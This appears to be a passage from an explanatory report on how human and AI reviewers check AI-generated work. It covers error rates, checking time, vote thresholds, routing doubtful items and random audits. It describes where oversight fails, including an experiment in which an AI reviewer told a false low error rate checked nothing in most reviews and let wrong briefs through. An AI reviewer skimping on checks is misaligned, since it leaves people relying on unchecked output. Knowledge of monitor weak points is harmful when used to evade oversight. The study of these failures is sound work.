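| 20% | 15.8 min | 4% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

Over most of the table, a better AI system saves time without making the finished work more accurate, because the worker checks less as errors become rarer and accepts a growing share of them. A high false approval rate may therefore be a sensible response to rare errors and modest stakes, though it could just as easily result from carelessness.

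Workers lose more time by trusting the AI too much than by trusting it too little. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall after accounting for the extra errors. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

The constant 0.85% depends on workers eventually finding any error if they keep looking, and much of the evidence on people is against this. If workers could never recognise a quarter of the errors, the share of drafts that go out wrong would be q/4 plus 0.85%, or 5.9% for the AI system that errs 20% of the time and 1.4% for the one that errs 2% of the time. A better AI system would then improve the finished work as well as speed it up. The model also leaves out false alarms, which waste time on correct drafts.

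Lijo tested two of the model's predictions, but with an AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of people. It checked short financial briefs, some with one planted error, and was told to count each lookup of a figure as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. As the formula predicts, it checked more on average when Lijo told it that errors were more common. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the figures, whereas under the formula, checks should get longer gradually.

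When 30% of the drafts were wrong but Lijo told the AI reviewer that the error rate was 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the reviewer knew the true rate. These results come from an AI reviewer following the costs in its instructions, so they are weak evidence about people, who get tired or bored and seldom know the error rate.

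There is some evidence that people make a similar trade-off between effort and mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with checking an AI's answers when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Lijo's model suggests that easier checking would reduce errors more reliably than a better AI system would, because halving κ roughly halves the share of drafts that go out wrong.

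*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue, where every minute spent on one output delays all the others. The reviewer therefore checks only outputs whose risk of error is above a threshold, which rises as delay does more harm and falls as missed errors do more harm. If a long queue doubles the cost of a reviewer's minute, Lijo's formula gives roughly twice as many missed errors, even though the reviewer acts sensibly. An employer who wants longer checks may have to hire more reviewers or send them less work.

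### Rare errors and unequal costs

When errors are rare, most of the alarms that even good judges raise are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are fake and judges perform as Kamali's did. After 1 second per image, they would catch 7 of the fakes and wrongly flag 277 photographs. After 20 seconds, they would catch 8 and wrongly flag 228. With the extra 5.3 hours of viewing, they would find one more fake, and about 97% of the images they flagged would still be genuine.

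People also get worse at finding errors when there are few to find. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), judges missed more targets as the targets became rarer. Combining several people's judgements mostly reduced the misses, but it failed when only 10% of the images contained a target. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets at that rate, and because they shared this error, a majority vote usually missed them too. If each of five judges independently misses 55% of the targets, for example, a majority vote misses 59%, and adding more judges increases that percentage.

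Better AI systems could therefore be harder to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate output can cost more to check, because inspectors are more likely to miss rare errors. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. Planting known errors among the outputs might help, but it takes many of them. Raising the error rate from 1% to 10% means adding 100 planted errors to every 1,000 outputs, and people in the experiment did badly at 10%.

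Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Approving a wrong drug dose could be far worse than sending back a correct one. If a false approval does c units of harm and a false rejection does r, the judge should reject an output whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds r/(r + c). If a false approval is nine times as harmful, that threshold is 10%.

Employers can apply the same idea to votes. Here three independent judges are each right 72% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike.

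| Reject the output if | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| at least one judge objects | 98% | 63% |
| at least two object | 81% | 19% |
| all three object | 37% | 2% |

All three rules cost the same, so an employer who knows which mistakes matter can gain a lot without paying for more time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) covers the case where false rejections do the most harm, because only a few of the many scientific solutions an AI system has produced are valid. Its automated method rejects as many invalid solutions as it can while limiting how many valid ones it rejects, and leaves the rest to experts. In a stylised model in *NOVA* (2026), the best amount of checking per candidate similarly rises as genuine discoveries become rarer.

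An employer can also work out how much a missed error would have to cost to justify a longer limit, which Lijo calls the break-even defect cost. When the viewing time is cut from 20 seconds to 1, judges save 19 seconds per image but miss 10 more of every 100 fakes. If one image in ten is fake, they save about 32 minutes per 100 images and miss one more fake. The short limit is worthwhile only if a missed fake takes less than 32 minutes to deal with, and this threshold is somewhat lower if wrongly flagged photographs also take up time.

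### Sending extra time to doubtful items

An employer can give some items more time than others. In the example with 10 fakes among 1,000 images, judges could view every image for 1 second, then spend 20 seconds on each of the 284 they flagged. This takes 1.9 hours of viewing, compared with 5.6 hours if every image gets 20 seconds. If the second look is independent of the first, judges wrongly flag 64 photographs instead of 228. They also catch only 6 fakes instead of 8, because they never look again at the fakes they missed the first time.

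Having people recheck only the verdicts an AI judge is less confident in can save much of the work. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), one AI judge was at least 90% confident in 1,155 of its 1,500 verdicts on RewardBench, a public test. Only 24 of these verdicts (2.1%) were wrong, and they made up 21% of its errors. People who rechecked the other 345 could in principle correct nearly 80% of the errors with 23% of the work of rechecking every verdict.

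That depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. On another test in the same paper, 94% of a different AI judge's errors were among its confident verdicts, so rechecking its doubtful ones would have fixed almost none of them. The paper attributes the errors on that test mostly to faulty gold labels, which would make the true figure lower.

Employers can also route time between kinds of task. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a company that uses AI predictions for many tasks and has a limited number of human labels to correct them. The best number of labels for each task is proportional to

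√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

Difficulty here means how much people's answers still vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. In a survey of 68 questions, the hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, so at equal importance and cost it should get about three times as many labels. The company doesn't know the difficulties beforehand, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates them as the labels come in. Compared with spreading labels evenly, the method saved up to 22.7% of the labels in simulated data but only up to 4.5% in the real survey. An even split may be good enough unless tasks differ greatly.

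Both approaches treat disagreement or low confidence as the sign that an item needs attention. When people all make the same mistake, their answers hardly vary, so the formula counts the task as easy and gives it few labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) raises the same problem for panels of AI judges, where a wrong verdict can stay hidden if at least 80% of the panel agree on it. The paper's risk measure separated right from wrong verdicts better than the alternatives on items with that much agreement, but nobody seems to have tried it on human judges.

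*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows how much it matters whether errors are independent. Its system reads historical documents with two AI models, accepts a label when they agree and sends only disagreements to people, so no person sees a wrong label that both models chose. The models err on about 8.7% and 4.4% of labels. If their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong label less than 0.4% of the time. If the second model made only errors that the first also made, the figure would be 4.4%.

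People may share such errors too. *Averaging Bias*, a 2026 study of how people check summaries, looked at sentences that human judges had marked as faithful to the source. Five AI judges agreed that part of the sentence was unsupported in 13.9% of cases in one data set and 9.8% in another. The researchers inspected ten flagged sentences from each data set and confirmed an error in four and five of them, respectively. This suggests that roughly 5% of the approved sentences contained a mistake, often one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate sentence, though 20 sentences are too few for a firm estimate.

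In the earlier illustration, a fifth of the items are misleading. If five quick judges vote on each item and the employer sends every 3–2 split for a slow check, 29% of the items get one. On another 9%, at least four of the five judges agree on the wrong answer, so routing misses the error. Final accuracy would therefore be 91% even if the slow checks were always right.

More quick judges would help here, because large crowds would split about 65 to 35 on the misleading items and 81 to 19 on the others, making the misleading ones more disputed. But if only 10% of judges got the misleading items right, the crowd would split 90 to 10 on those, and using slow checks on the most disputed items would target the wrong ones.

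One safeguard is to spend part of the budget on slow checks of randomly chosen items, however confident the first judges were. This takes many checks when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approved outputs are wrong, an employer needs to check about 300 of them at random and find no errors, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each. If the checkers themselves accept three-quarters of wrong outputs, the employer can conclude from the same result only that the error rate is below about 4%.
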